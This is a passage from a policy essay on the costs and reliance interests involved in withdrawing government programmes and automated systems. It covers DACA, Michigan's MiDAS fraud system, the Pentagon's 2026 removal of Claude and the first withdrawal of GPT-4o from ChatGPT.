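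The English doctrine gives weaker protection against broad changes of policy. In *Begbie* (1999), a family argued that Labour had promised, before winning the 1997 election, that children already receiving public money for private-school fees would keep it until they left school. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the promise, partly because Labour had made it in opposition and Parliament had since passed a law ending the scheme. One judge added that courts should interfere less when a decision affects the public at large. English courts also require a promise to be clear and unqualified. DACA covered hundreds of thousands of people, and DHS had qualified it from the start, so an English court would probably not have enforced it either.

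### If a benefits agency withdrew an AI system

None of these cases involved AI, so we can only infer how they would apply to an AI system. Suppose a US federal agency has used an AI system to decide disability benefit claims for three years and now wants to return that work to caseworkers.

Most claimants rely on the money rather than on the method used to approve it. Someone who signed a lease after the software approved their claim loses nothing if the agency stops using the software and leaves past awards alone. If the agency reopened those awards, courts would probably give the claimants' reliance heavy weight. The Constitution also requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government cuts off many benefits.

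People still waiting for a decision would have a weaker case. Even if the system took two days and a caseworker four months, a court would probably not treat the hope of a quick answer as serious reliance. Published instructions could strengthen their case. If the agency had told applicants that a form from their doctor was enough, and caseworkers then rejected them for not sending a specialist's report, the applicants could make the same complaint as the e-cigarette companies, though the result would depend on how firm the instructions had been.

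Some of the agency's staff may have retrained to supervise the system or moved for the new job. They would mostly have to use employment law and union agreements, because a court reviewing the withdrawal would probably give their plans little weight. *Encino* may be their best precedent, since the Court considered pay that employers and employees had negotiated under the old policy. But the employers in that case were car dealers, outside businesses that the Labor Department regulated, while these staff work for the agency that is changing its policy.

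What the supplier can recover depends on its contract. US government contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work done and the cost of winding up, but not for the profits the supplier expected later. If a five-year contract would have earned the supplier $4 million a year in profit and the agency ends it after two years, the supplier cannot recover the other $12 million. The supplier could rely on *Winstar* only if the agency had promised to bear the cost of a change. A supplier that built a data centre in the hope of a renewal bears that risk itself.

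The agency has relied on the system too. If it has let its experienced caseworkers go, it may need a year or more to replace them, and claimants would wait longer in the meantime. This disruption could easily be the worst consequence of withdrawing the system, but a court would probably not count it as a reliance interest. The law on reliance is therefore a poor guide to how hard withdrawal would be.

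### Whether the protection is fair

The best argument for protecting reliance is that the government often invites it. To get DACA, people gave immigration officials their names, addresses and fingerprints, which made them easier to find and deport if the policy ended. Employers gained trained workers, and the government collected those workers' taxes. A new government may have good reasons to change course, but it seems fair to ask it to first consider what will happen to people who accepted its predecessor's offer.

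The main objection is that officials can use reliance to bind their successors. A president could enrol as many people as possible in a programme before leaving office, a tactic similar to the defensive agency design that Pierson described. In 2016 Americans elected a president who had promised to end DACA, and ten years later it still exists. People who wanted it to end have no reliance interest they can raise in court.

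The legal scholar Louis Kaplow raised a different objection in 1986. If the government compensates people whenever the law changes, they will invest as though it never will, much as a homeowner with cheap flood insurance may build too close to a river. This argument is stronger for companies than for individuals, because companies are better able to bear the risk of a policy change. A software supplier can charge more for a contract that might end early, or sell to other customers as well. A sixteen-year-old deciding whether to train as a nurse has no such options, and nobody gains if she decides not to. Yet companies are also better able to negotiate a promise from the government, which helps explain why the banks in *Winstar* received damages while DACA recipients won only the right to have DHS consider their situation.

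The objection that courts bind later voters has some force against *Coughlan*, where the court enforced the promise itself. It is weaker against *Regents*, because a government that has considered reliance may still do what it was elected to do. The main problem in *Regents* was delay, since a duty that DHS might have met in a few weeks kept DACA in place for the rest of a presidential term. Courts could reduce such delays by setting short deadlines, as the judge in Washington did in 2018 by giving DHS 90 days. If DHS had used that time to make a new decision, it could have begun defending that decision in court two years before the Supreme Court ruled.

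## Michigan's automated fraud system for unemployment benefits

Unlike the DACA recipients, who sued to keep a policy, unemployed people in Michigan sued to end one. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The software produced tens of thousands of fraud findings, and the agency later reversed about 70 per cent of those it reviewed. The agency stopped the automatic findings after 22 months, but compensating people took much longer, and it did not finish replacing the software until November 2026.

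According to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and the agency used it to collect taxes from employers and pay benefits as well as to look for fraud. It cost $47 million, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Its fraud findings came from fixed if-then rules, so it was far simpler than a modern AI model.

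### From a mismatch to a debt

Michigan law treats an overpayment as fraud only if the person intentionally made a false statement or left something out. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a later lawsuit, explains how MiDAS found fraud without being able to assess anyone's intentions.

MiDAS first compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the weeks in which a person had claimed benefits. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job, and truthfully claimed $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign $500 of wages to every week, so the person would seem to have hidden eight weeks of earnings.

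MiDAS then sent a questionnaire on whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. It found fraud if the person chose "I needed the money" or answered that somebody else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. It also found fraud if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Federal inspectors later found that most of the automatic findings they reviewed came from unanswered questionnaires.

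Many people probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years, so some of the people it accused had stopped claiming benefits long ago and had little reason to log in. The email alerts did not mention fraud, and the software kept sending letters to addresses that earlier mail had come back from.

The agency demanded the benefits back, plus interest of 1 per cent a month. It added a penalty of four times the overpayment, or usually twice for overpayments under $500. In the example above, the person would owe $2,400 in benefits and a $9,600 penalty. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could seize their tax refunds and then part of their wages. It billed Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

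### What the staff did

One of the agency's contractors recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff had considered such findings too harsh on claimants, and their reluctance may have been the main protection for people who had made honest mistakes.

Employees still took part in many cases. An examiner opened Cahoo's case, for example, after her former employer disputed her claim. But staff who decided a case used the same if-then rules as the software. According to press accounts, the agency cut about a third of its workforce around the time of the launch, though it is unclear how many of those jobs involved working on fraud cases.

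The extent of the automation is also disputed. The agency once estimated that only 14.8 per cent of the findings might have been fully automatic, in the plaintiffs' sense of the term. In its final review, it classed 64 per cent of the cases it examined as decided by computer. The two figures probably reflect different definitions, since a case could pass through several stages and a person could handle nearly any of them.

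### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016 the state published the results of its first review, which had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings, or 93 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017). The complete review covered far more cases and overturned a smaller share. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for the cases that nobody had appealed.

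| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The total share is based on the 43,928 reversals that MIRS News Service reported. The cases from this period involved 49,910 people, some with more than one case. The state has acknowledged only that MiDAS falsely accused at least 20,000 people. Press reports and later studies often put the number at 40,000 people, but that figure is close to the number of cases the computer decided alone.

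Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. According to the state, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 per cent error rate is therefore a rate of false fraud findings. These errors were still very serious, because a fraud finding could multiply a person's debt by five.

Investigators' findings were also wrong in 44 per cent of cases. The investigators may have received harder cases, but an error rate this high suggests that the rules were at fault as well as the lack of human review. A lawyer told Metro Times that staff continued to apply many of the same abusive standards by hand after the automation ended.

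### What kept it going

Penalty income fits Pierson's mechanisms most closely, because it gave the state a financial interest in fraud findings. The fund that received the penalties grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2017), which cites the legislature's fiscal agency. Some of this growth may have come before MiDAS. In December 2016, while most of the accused were still waiting for refunds, legislators moved $10 million from the fund into the state budget (WSWS 2016).

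Yet the agency was still collecting this money when it switched off the automatic findings, so the income did not prevent the switch-off. It may have done more to slow the refunds. By December 2016, sixteen months after the switch-off, the agency had repaid only $5.4 million to 2,571 people.

MiDAS as a whole is a better example of increasing returns, since the agency had paid a high set-up cost and then ran all its taxes and benefits on the software. The agency kept using it after 2015, and rules in the code continued to cause errors. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, state auditors found in December 2023 that the agency had miscalculated penalties in about half of cases because it had programmed the software incorrectly. This time the penalties were too low, perhaps by $840 million in total. In its response, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) complained of "tremendous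 challenges" from its ageing computer system.

The code did not make the automatic findings hard to stop, because MiDAS had a setting for each type of issue that let officials choose between an automatic decision, one guided by the software and one made by staff. Changing that setting was no harder in 2015 than in 2013, so the setting does not fit Pierson's definition of path dependence. The job cuts could have made it harder each year to return to human decisions, but their effect seems limited. The agency re-examined more than 60,000 cases by August 2017, though perhaps by taking people away from other work.

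Weak appeals hid how often the system was wrong, but they did not make it more valuable to anyone, so they are closer to ordinary bureaucratic delay. Claimants could appeal in several stages, from the agency itself up to the state courts, but appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from these two years, or 7 per cent. The agency did not state in its notices that people with a good reason could appeal late. More than 26,000 unemployment appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). A successful appeal changed only that claimant's case, and the rule that had produced the error stayed in the software.

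The agency could seize money even from someone who had appealed on time. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He appealed on time and sent in his evidence, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits, and it later returned the money.

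The people harmed by these errors had little political power. Unemployment is usually temporary, so claimants rarely form lasting organisations, and many of the accused had already found other jobs. Someone who lost a refund could trace the loss to the agency but had no way of knowing that thousands of others were in the same position. Insurers can warn millions of members when the government proposes to cut payments to Medicare Advantage, but nobody had a similar reason to warn Michigan's claimants. The agency also lost little by making a false accusation, and it collected a penalty if the person did not fight it.

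### How Michigan reversed it

The first effective opposition came from outside the agency. In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials in a case called *Zynda*, with help from the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity in Detroit, and the United Auto Workers union. In July the state's auditor general criticised the agency's handling of returned mail. In August the agency switched off automatic fraud findings, although no court had ordered it to. A federal appeals court later wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that problems with the system had prompted the decision. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuit also played a part.

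That November the US Department of Labor concluded that the state had broken federal law, partly by finding intentional fraud without having an employee assess whether the person had meant to deceive. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the state to review its old findings. In February 2017 the state settled *Zynda* and agreed to the review. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, and in August the state announced refunds of $20.8 million, part of which came from the penalty fund.

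Changing the penalties required legislation. Wanda Stokes, whose department oversaw the agency, told the Associated Press (2017) that the agency could not lower the penalties on its own because the law fixed them at 400 per cent. Legislators amended the unemployment law later that year.

Refunds returned money the state had wrongly taken, but they did not make up for a bankruptcy or months without wages. Bauserman had sued for damages in 2015, and the state first argued that the suit was too late. An appeals court agreed in 2017, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019. It allowed claims only from people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). This excluded anyone from whom the agency had first collected money during the system's first 17 months.

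The state then argued that nobody could claim damages for a breach of the Michigan constitution unless the legislature had authorized them. In July 2022 the court rejected this argument four to three. The majority held that people can claim damages for such a breach unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an earlier test, under which courts could sometimes award damages, but thought this case did not meet it. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2024.

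Cahoo's separate federal case did much less for the accused as a group. The judge refused to let her and four others represent about 67,000 people, because the software and staff had handled their cases in too many different ways. In 2023 the appeals court granted two supervisors immunity, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money.

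The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced MiDAS mainly because of the system's age and its difficulty processing claims during the pandemic. The agency gave these reasons in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022), when it chose the consulting firm for the work. A Bridge Michigan headline put the price at $78 million. The agency expected the new system to be fully working in 2025, according to FOX 17's *Deloitte to design and install new computer system*, but it opened the part for employers' taxes in February 2026 and the rest on 9 November. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the old website is permanently offline and that some claimants may receive mistaken late notices because of the changeover.

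Michigan still uses automation. According to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026), state officials want the new system to handle standard procedures so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims. People can also no longer file new claims by phone, a loss for anyone who relied on it.

### Whether reversal took nine years

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) studies six state and county welfare systems, with Michigan as its main evidence. Dedyaev argues that such systems drift easily from supporting people towards controlling them, but return to support only after a court ruling, new legislation or a scandal. He calls this a ratchet and explains it partly with Pierson's theory. Officials can count the money they recover and the violations they detect, and cite both in budget requests, but they find it much harder to count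 the crises they prevented.

New York is his best example of this mechanism. Its labour department publicly claimed more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud", but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. The auditors had no power to force a change, and the system stayed as it was.

To show how hard reversal is, Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started Michigan's automatic fraud findings in 2013 with the nine years it took to reverse them. He seems to count from the lawsuits of 2015 to the settlement of 2024, which combines several tasks that finished at very different times.

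| Step | Date | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agency stops automatic fraud findings | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months |
| Agency finishes reviewing old findings | August 2017 | 3 years 10 months |
| Michigan Supreme Court allows damages | July 2022 | 8 years 9 months |
| Court approves the $20 million settlement | 2024 | Over 10 years |
| Agency finishes replacing the software | November 2026 | 13 years 1 month |

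The agency had already stopped making automatic findings before any of the outside interventions that Dedyaev credits with ending them: the *Zynda* settlement, the 2017 amendments, the Supreme Court ruling and the damages settlement. These interventions dealt with the harm the findings had caused and made it harder to repeat.

He also understates how much work it took to set up the system. The agency and its contractors began developing the software in 2011 and took about two years to build it, but the agency ended the automatic findings within four months of the first lawsuit. Compensation took nine years mostly because the state contested its liability, and the same legal questions would have arisen if human officials had wrongly taken people's money.

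Part of Dedyaev's argument still holds after this correction. The agency stopped only after outsiders complained, and claimants bore most of the harm from the delay. But his estimate of the cost of reversal rests on one case, because Michigan's is the only one of the six where he could observe a full reversal. He also made all 84 of the study's coding judgements himself. He mistakenly writes that MiDAS, like New York's system, came out of the pandemic, which weakens the comparison he uses to argue that crises only speed up the drift towards control.

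### The contrary case in Los Angeles County

Dedyaev included one system that he expected to drift towards control, but over four years it did not do so on any of the six features he tracked. Since 2021 Los Angeles County has used this system, a model that combines records from several agencies, to find people at high risk of becoming homeless and offer them help. The pressure to produce countable results was strong, as California spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people rose.

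He credits four features of its design. The model cannot punish anyone, so if it wrongly picks somebody, the county pays for help that person did not need. People exercise judgement early in the process, and the model's output is not itself a decision. No law ties anyone's entitlements to its predictions. The county also agreed to continuous outside evaluation, including an experiment. Its early results suggest that the programme substantially reduces homelessness, but the full results are not yet out.

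The first feature probably matters most, but it comes partly from the task. A state that investigates fraud has to be able to accuse people, so Michigan could not simply have copied the county's design. It could have taken on more of the burden of errors itself, for example by collecting nothing until an employee had reviewed the evidence and spoken to the person. The county's design can also harm people, since someone the model wrongly rates as low risk may get no help and lose their home.

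The same design may leave the county's system with few defenders, because the people the model would have picked next year would not know what they had missed if the county stopped using it. No law would prevent the county from doing so.

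## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Michigan's agency could stop its automatic fraud findings by changing a setting in its own software. The US Department of Defense faced a larger job in March 2026, when it ordered staff to remove Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, from all its systems within 180 days. Military staff were using Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software, and many of them wanted to keep it. But the department was in a strong position because it could give orders to most of Claude's users and needed no new law. In October, a little over a month after the deadline, it said it had stopped using Claude.

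Other companies' models took over most of Claude's work. The case is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to change AI suppliers, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to stop using AI.

### The dispute over how the military could use Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already worked with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to make Claude the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified government networks (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

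Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic had asked how the military was using Claude, and that officials then feared the company might try to block some operations.

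The department argued that a supplier that restricts lawful uses of an important tool is inserting itself into the chain of command. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses that worried Anthropic. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he added that people had to trust the military, to some degree, to act properly. On weapons, this assurance was weaker than it sounded, because Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials approve such weapons.

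Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that he also said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not involve the company in operational decisions. There is no public evidence that the department was using Claude, or any similar model, in autonomous weapons, so the dispute over weapons, at least, seems to have been mostly about what the department might do later.

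Anthropic rejected the department's final terms on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving those that already depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth said the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign companies that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and the removal order followed on 6 March.

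The department had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version, along with Hegseth's instruction that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allowed the removal to continue. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

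Even a final court victory for Anthropic might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the California ruling left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. The judge objected to the punishment that went with that choice.

### What staff and contractors had built

In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times published. Adoption of Claude had been strong, and the military was still using it in the conflict with Iran after the designation. Many of the department's programmers wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Others had built agents, AI programs that carry out several steps by themselves, to search through large amounts of data.

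The largest system affected was Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. It contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says it takes minutes. The work lies in changing everything that people have adjusted to fit the old model. Suppose Claude lists the vehicles mentioned in a report, one per line, and a mapping program reads the list. If the new model adds an explanatory sentence at the top, the mapping program may fail. The correction might take only an hour, but somebody has to find the fault first, and a large office may have hundreds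 of such workflows.

Users also have to learn the new model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people work with automated systems, told Scientific American that she worried about the first months after the change. Staff had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and they might keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Kahn also said the military's dependence on Claude was limited. In her account, the department used it mainly as a chatbot on top of existing software and did not connect it to anything that could fire a weapon, so removing it would slow people down but would not stop the underlying systems from working. The agents and workflows that Reuters described suggest that some offices relied on it more heavily.

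The other expected obstacle was security approval, which any replacement needed before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office could take months. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

Some staff put off replacing Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ended. Contractors had to decide whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

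Waiting was reasonable for anyone who expected a settlement, because an office that switched at once might have to pay to switch again a few months later. It is also a small example of adaptive expectations, since offices that expected Claude to return had little reason to invest in a replacement.

Waiting partly worked for civilian agencies. On 26 March the California judge temporarily blocked the president's order, and the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, put Anthropic back on its approved lists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). An agency that had put off removing Claude for a month could keep using it. The Pentagon's staff gained much less from waiting, because the designation before the Washington court stayed in force.

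### How long the removal took

The removal took about seven months, well short of the 12 to 18 that Saunders had suggested for certification alone.

| Date | Stage | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Department orders the removal | – |
| 2 September 2026 | Deadline | 180 days |
| 10 September 2026 | Michael says about 90% has moved | 188 days |
| 30 September 2026 | Michael's new target for finishing | 208 days |
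| October 2026 | Department says use has ended | About 7 months |
| March to September 2027 | Saunders's range, counted from the order | 12 to 18 months |

Saunders was describing how long certification could take from scratch, but some of the replacements had a head start. xAI won approval for classified use the same week the talks with Anthropic failed. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and by 1 May the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies covering classified systems.

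The department also controls much of its own approval process. When switching is difficult mainly because of an organisation's own procedures, the organisation can make it easier by rushing them, at some risk to security. The department probably did so here, although it has not said what it shortened or skipped. A principal that depended on an outside regulator for approval could not have done the same.

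The official account of the removal has gaps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael gave the 90 per cent figure to reporters at a conference. He did not explain what he was counting. If he meant users, most of them could have moved in a day by opening a different chatbot, while the remaining 10 per cent might have included those whose workflows were hardest to rebuild.

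Michael's account of Maven is harder to accept. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but sources told the BBC in late September that Claude was still in Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions and left some older workflows on Claude, though "all" would then be wrong. In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That leaves little time for Maven to have moved months before September. Michael had also led the failed negotiations, which gave him a reason to present the change as easy. It is therefore uncertain when Maven, the system where the date matters most, stopped using Claude.

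Michael also said that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok faster than either. In March a contractor had called Claude the best of the models and complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both statements could be true, because AI models improve a great deal in six months, but neither man published test results.

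The removal was fairly quick, but Palantir had to rebuild software, programmers lost tools and agents, and thousands of people had to learn new habits. In October, the Congressional Research Service still listed the difficulty and cost of switching between AI models as a question for Congress.

### Why Claude's defenders lost

Most of Claude's constituency worked for the Pentagon, which wanted to remove it. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Employees could delay and complain anonymously, but they could not lobby Congress as the Medicare insurers did, and they would have had little chance of suing over lost work as DACA recipients did over lost protection.

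Palantir might have been a more powerful defender, since its Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion. But it could keep those contracts by replacing Claude in its product, and fighting for Claude would have put them at risk. The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin had even less reason to resist. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work.

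Anthropic did fight, though the contract was a small part of its business. In February 2026 its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so even the contract's full $200 million would have been about 1.4 per cent of a year's sales. By May the annual rate had passed $47 billion. The designation was a far greater threat than losing the contract, because other customers might leave too. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

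Anthropic also didn't try to make the department's dependence painful. In February, Amodei promised to help with "a smooth transition to another provider" if the department dropped Claude, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Medicare insurers, by contrast, could threaten to leave a county and strand their members.

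Many outsiders objected, including a former CIA director and 17 former national security officials who in October asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. But they were mainly concerned about how the government had treated an American company, and few argued that the military could not manage without Claude.

### A new supplier for the same work

The department replaced its supplier but kept using AI, and made it available to more staff during the removal. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini. One official said in September that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

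The change of supplier was possible because the rival models do roughly the same things in roughly the same way. All of them take instructions in ordinary language and return text or code, so much of what a person learns from using one applies to the next. Three of the rivals already had contracts with the department on similar terms and had agreed to allow any lawful use, so the department did not have to wait for someone to develop and sell a substitute.

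The Pentagon's AI suppliers had rivals that could take over their work, unlike most of the public agencies Pierson had in mind. In this respect, the case is more like an ordinary market, where Liebowitz and Margolis expected lock-in to be rare, than like a pension system.

OpenAI can supply another model within weeks, but competition between AI companies would not have helped the department return the work to people, because no AI company can supply several hundred trained analysts with security clearances. The department would have had to find these analysts among its own staff or recruit and train them. The number it needed would depend on how much the work had grown since people last did it.

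Suppose an office has 20 analysts who each used to read 20 reports a day, or 400 in all. With an AI model to summarise the reports, each analyst handles 100, and the office takes in 2,000 a day. If the office changes models, it may lose a few weeks to rebuilding and then return to 2,000. If it gives up AI, it must hire 80 more analysts or leave 1,600 reports a day unread, and by then other parts of the military may have come to expect the higher output.

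There is a little evidence that people took work back from Claude. In March an official told Reuters that staff were doing some of its former tasks by hand, such as searching large data sets with Microsoft Excel. So some staff could still do this work without AI. But they did it as a stopgap, the official thought the change was wasteful, and Reuters did not report how much work they completed. Nobody tried to run Maven's analysis by hand for six months, so we don't know whether the department could have done it.

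Another official told Vincent that, using Claude at home, they could finish in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and it does not compare working with AI to working without it, because the government systems included the models on GenAI.mil. The official blamed the limits of that portal, where users could not build agents or connect the models to their email. If the official is right, many staff did not yet depend heavily on AI for their unclassified work, and giving it up in September 2026 would have disrupted that work less than it will once the portal has those features.

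The difference between changing suppliers and giving up AI matters most if something is wrong with all the models. The Congressional Research Service cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If such a weakness led to a serious military failure, switching to another company's model might not remove the weakness. The department would then need to restrict its use of AI or stop using it for some tasks, and it could learn little from its experience in 2026 about how to do so.

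### Several suppliers as a safeguard

Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He argued that the leading model changes every month or even every week, so a department with one supplier could end up with an inferior tool.

The appeals court's majority raised a different danger. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had promised to avoid disruption, and the majority did not need to find that it would ever cause any. Still, a supplier's conditions are more worrying when the customer cannot quickly switch to another. If a second model had been running on the same networks in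 January, the department would have had less to fear from Anthropic's terms and might have negotiated more calmly.

The department had signed contracts with four companies in July 2025, but seven months later Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to be in use on its classified networks. A contract with a second supplier does not help much in an emergency until that supplier has passed the security review and someone has tested its model on the actual work.

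Keeping a second model ready costs money every year, even if it is never used. Suppose an office has 50 workflows, and rebuilding each one for a new model takes eight days of staff time, or 400 days in all. Testing and adjusting each workflow on a second model takes two days a year, or 100 days in all, and makes rebuilding unnecessary. Counting only staff time, the testing is worthwhile if the chance of a forced switch is more than one in four each year. If the interruption would also lose the office the equivalent of 600 days' work, the total loss from a forced switch would be 1,000 days, and the testing would be worthwhile if the chance were more than one in ten.

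Customers of AI companies have already lost access for several unrelated reasons, so one in four no longer seems far too high for a major supplier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers until the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. A business in Ohio that had built its software around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for up to 18 days because of an order unrelated to the business.

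Having several suppliers helps a buyer less when they all insist on the same terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of Hegseth's announcement that he shared Anthropic's limits on military use. OpenAI's first agreement with the department still accepted the demand for flexibility. OpenAI added protections against surveillance after a public backlash and objections from its own staff. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same two exceptions, the department would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or go without one.

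Federal purchasing rules address part of this. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to use contract terms to guard against dependence on one AI supplier. For example, an agency can require that it be able to move its data and models elsewhere, that the supplier pass on the knowledge needed to run the system, and that prices be clear. The office also told agencies to plan for the end of a contract, including what rights they will keep to the data and other products of the work.

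These rules would have done little to help the Pentagon. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, after the department had signed with the four companies, and they exempt AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes classified military networks. Because of this exemption, the rules don't apply in some of the places where sudden withdrawal could do the most harm, although the department can write similar terms into its own contracts.

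Even where the rules apply, portable data would have solved only some of the problems that Pentagon staff described in March. An office that owns all its prompts may still find that they work badly on another model, and it can learn this in advance only by running them on a second model from time to time. An agency that wants to be able to do the work without any AI also needs to keep some of its own people in practice, which a contract with a software company cannot do.

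## The withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

Pentagon staff who wanted to keep Claude complained anonymously to protect their careers. ChatGPT users had no such worry when OpenAI removed the GPT-4o model in August 2025. They protested in public, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Six months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o again, and protests did not bring it back.

GPT-4o was a consumer product with no delegated public power, and a company rather than a government decided to withdraw it. The case is still useful because it shows how quickly ordinary people, with no existing organisation or paid lobbyists, will act together to defend an AI system they rely on. It also allows a rare comparison between two attempts to withdraw the same system.

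### Two attempts in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that there was no transition period, and old conversations opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other programs to OpenAI's models.

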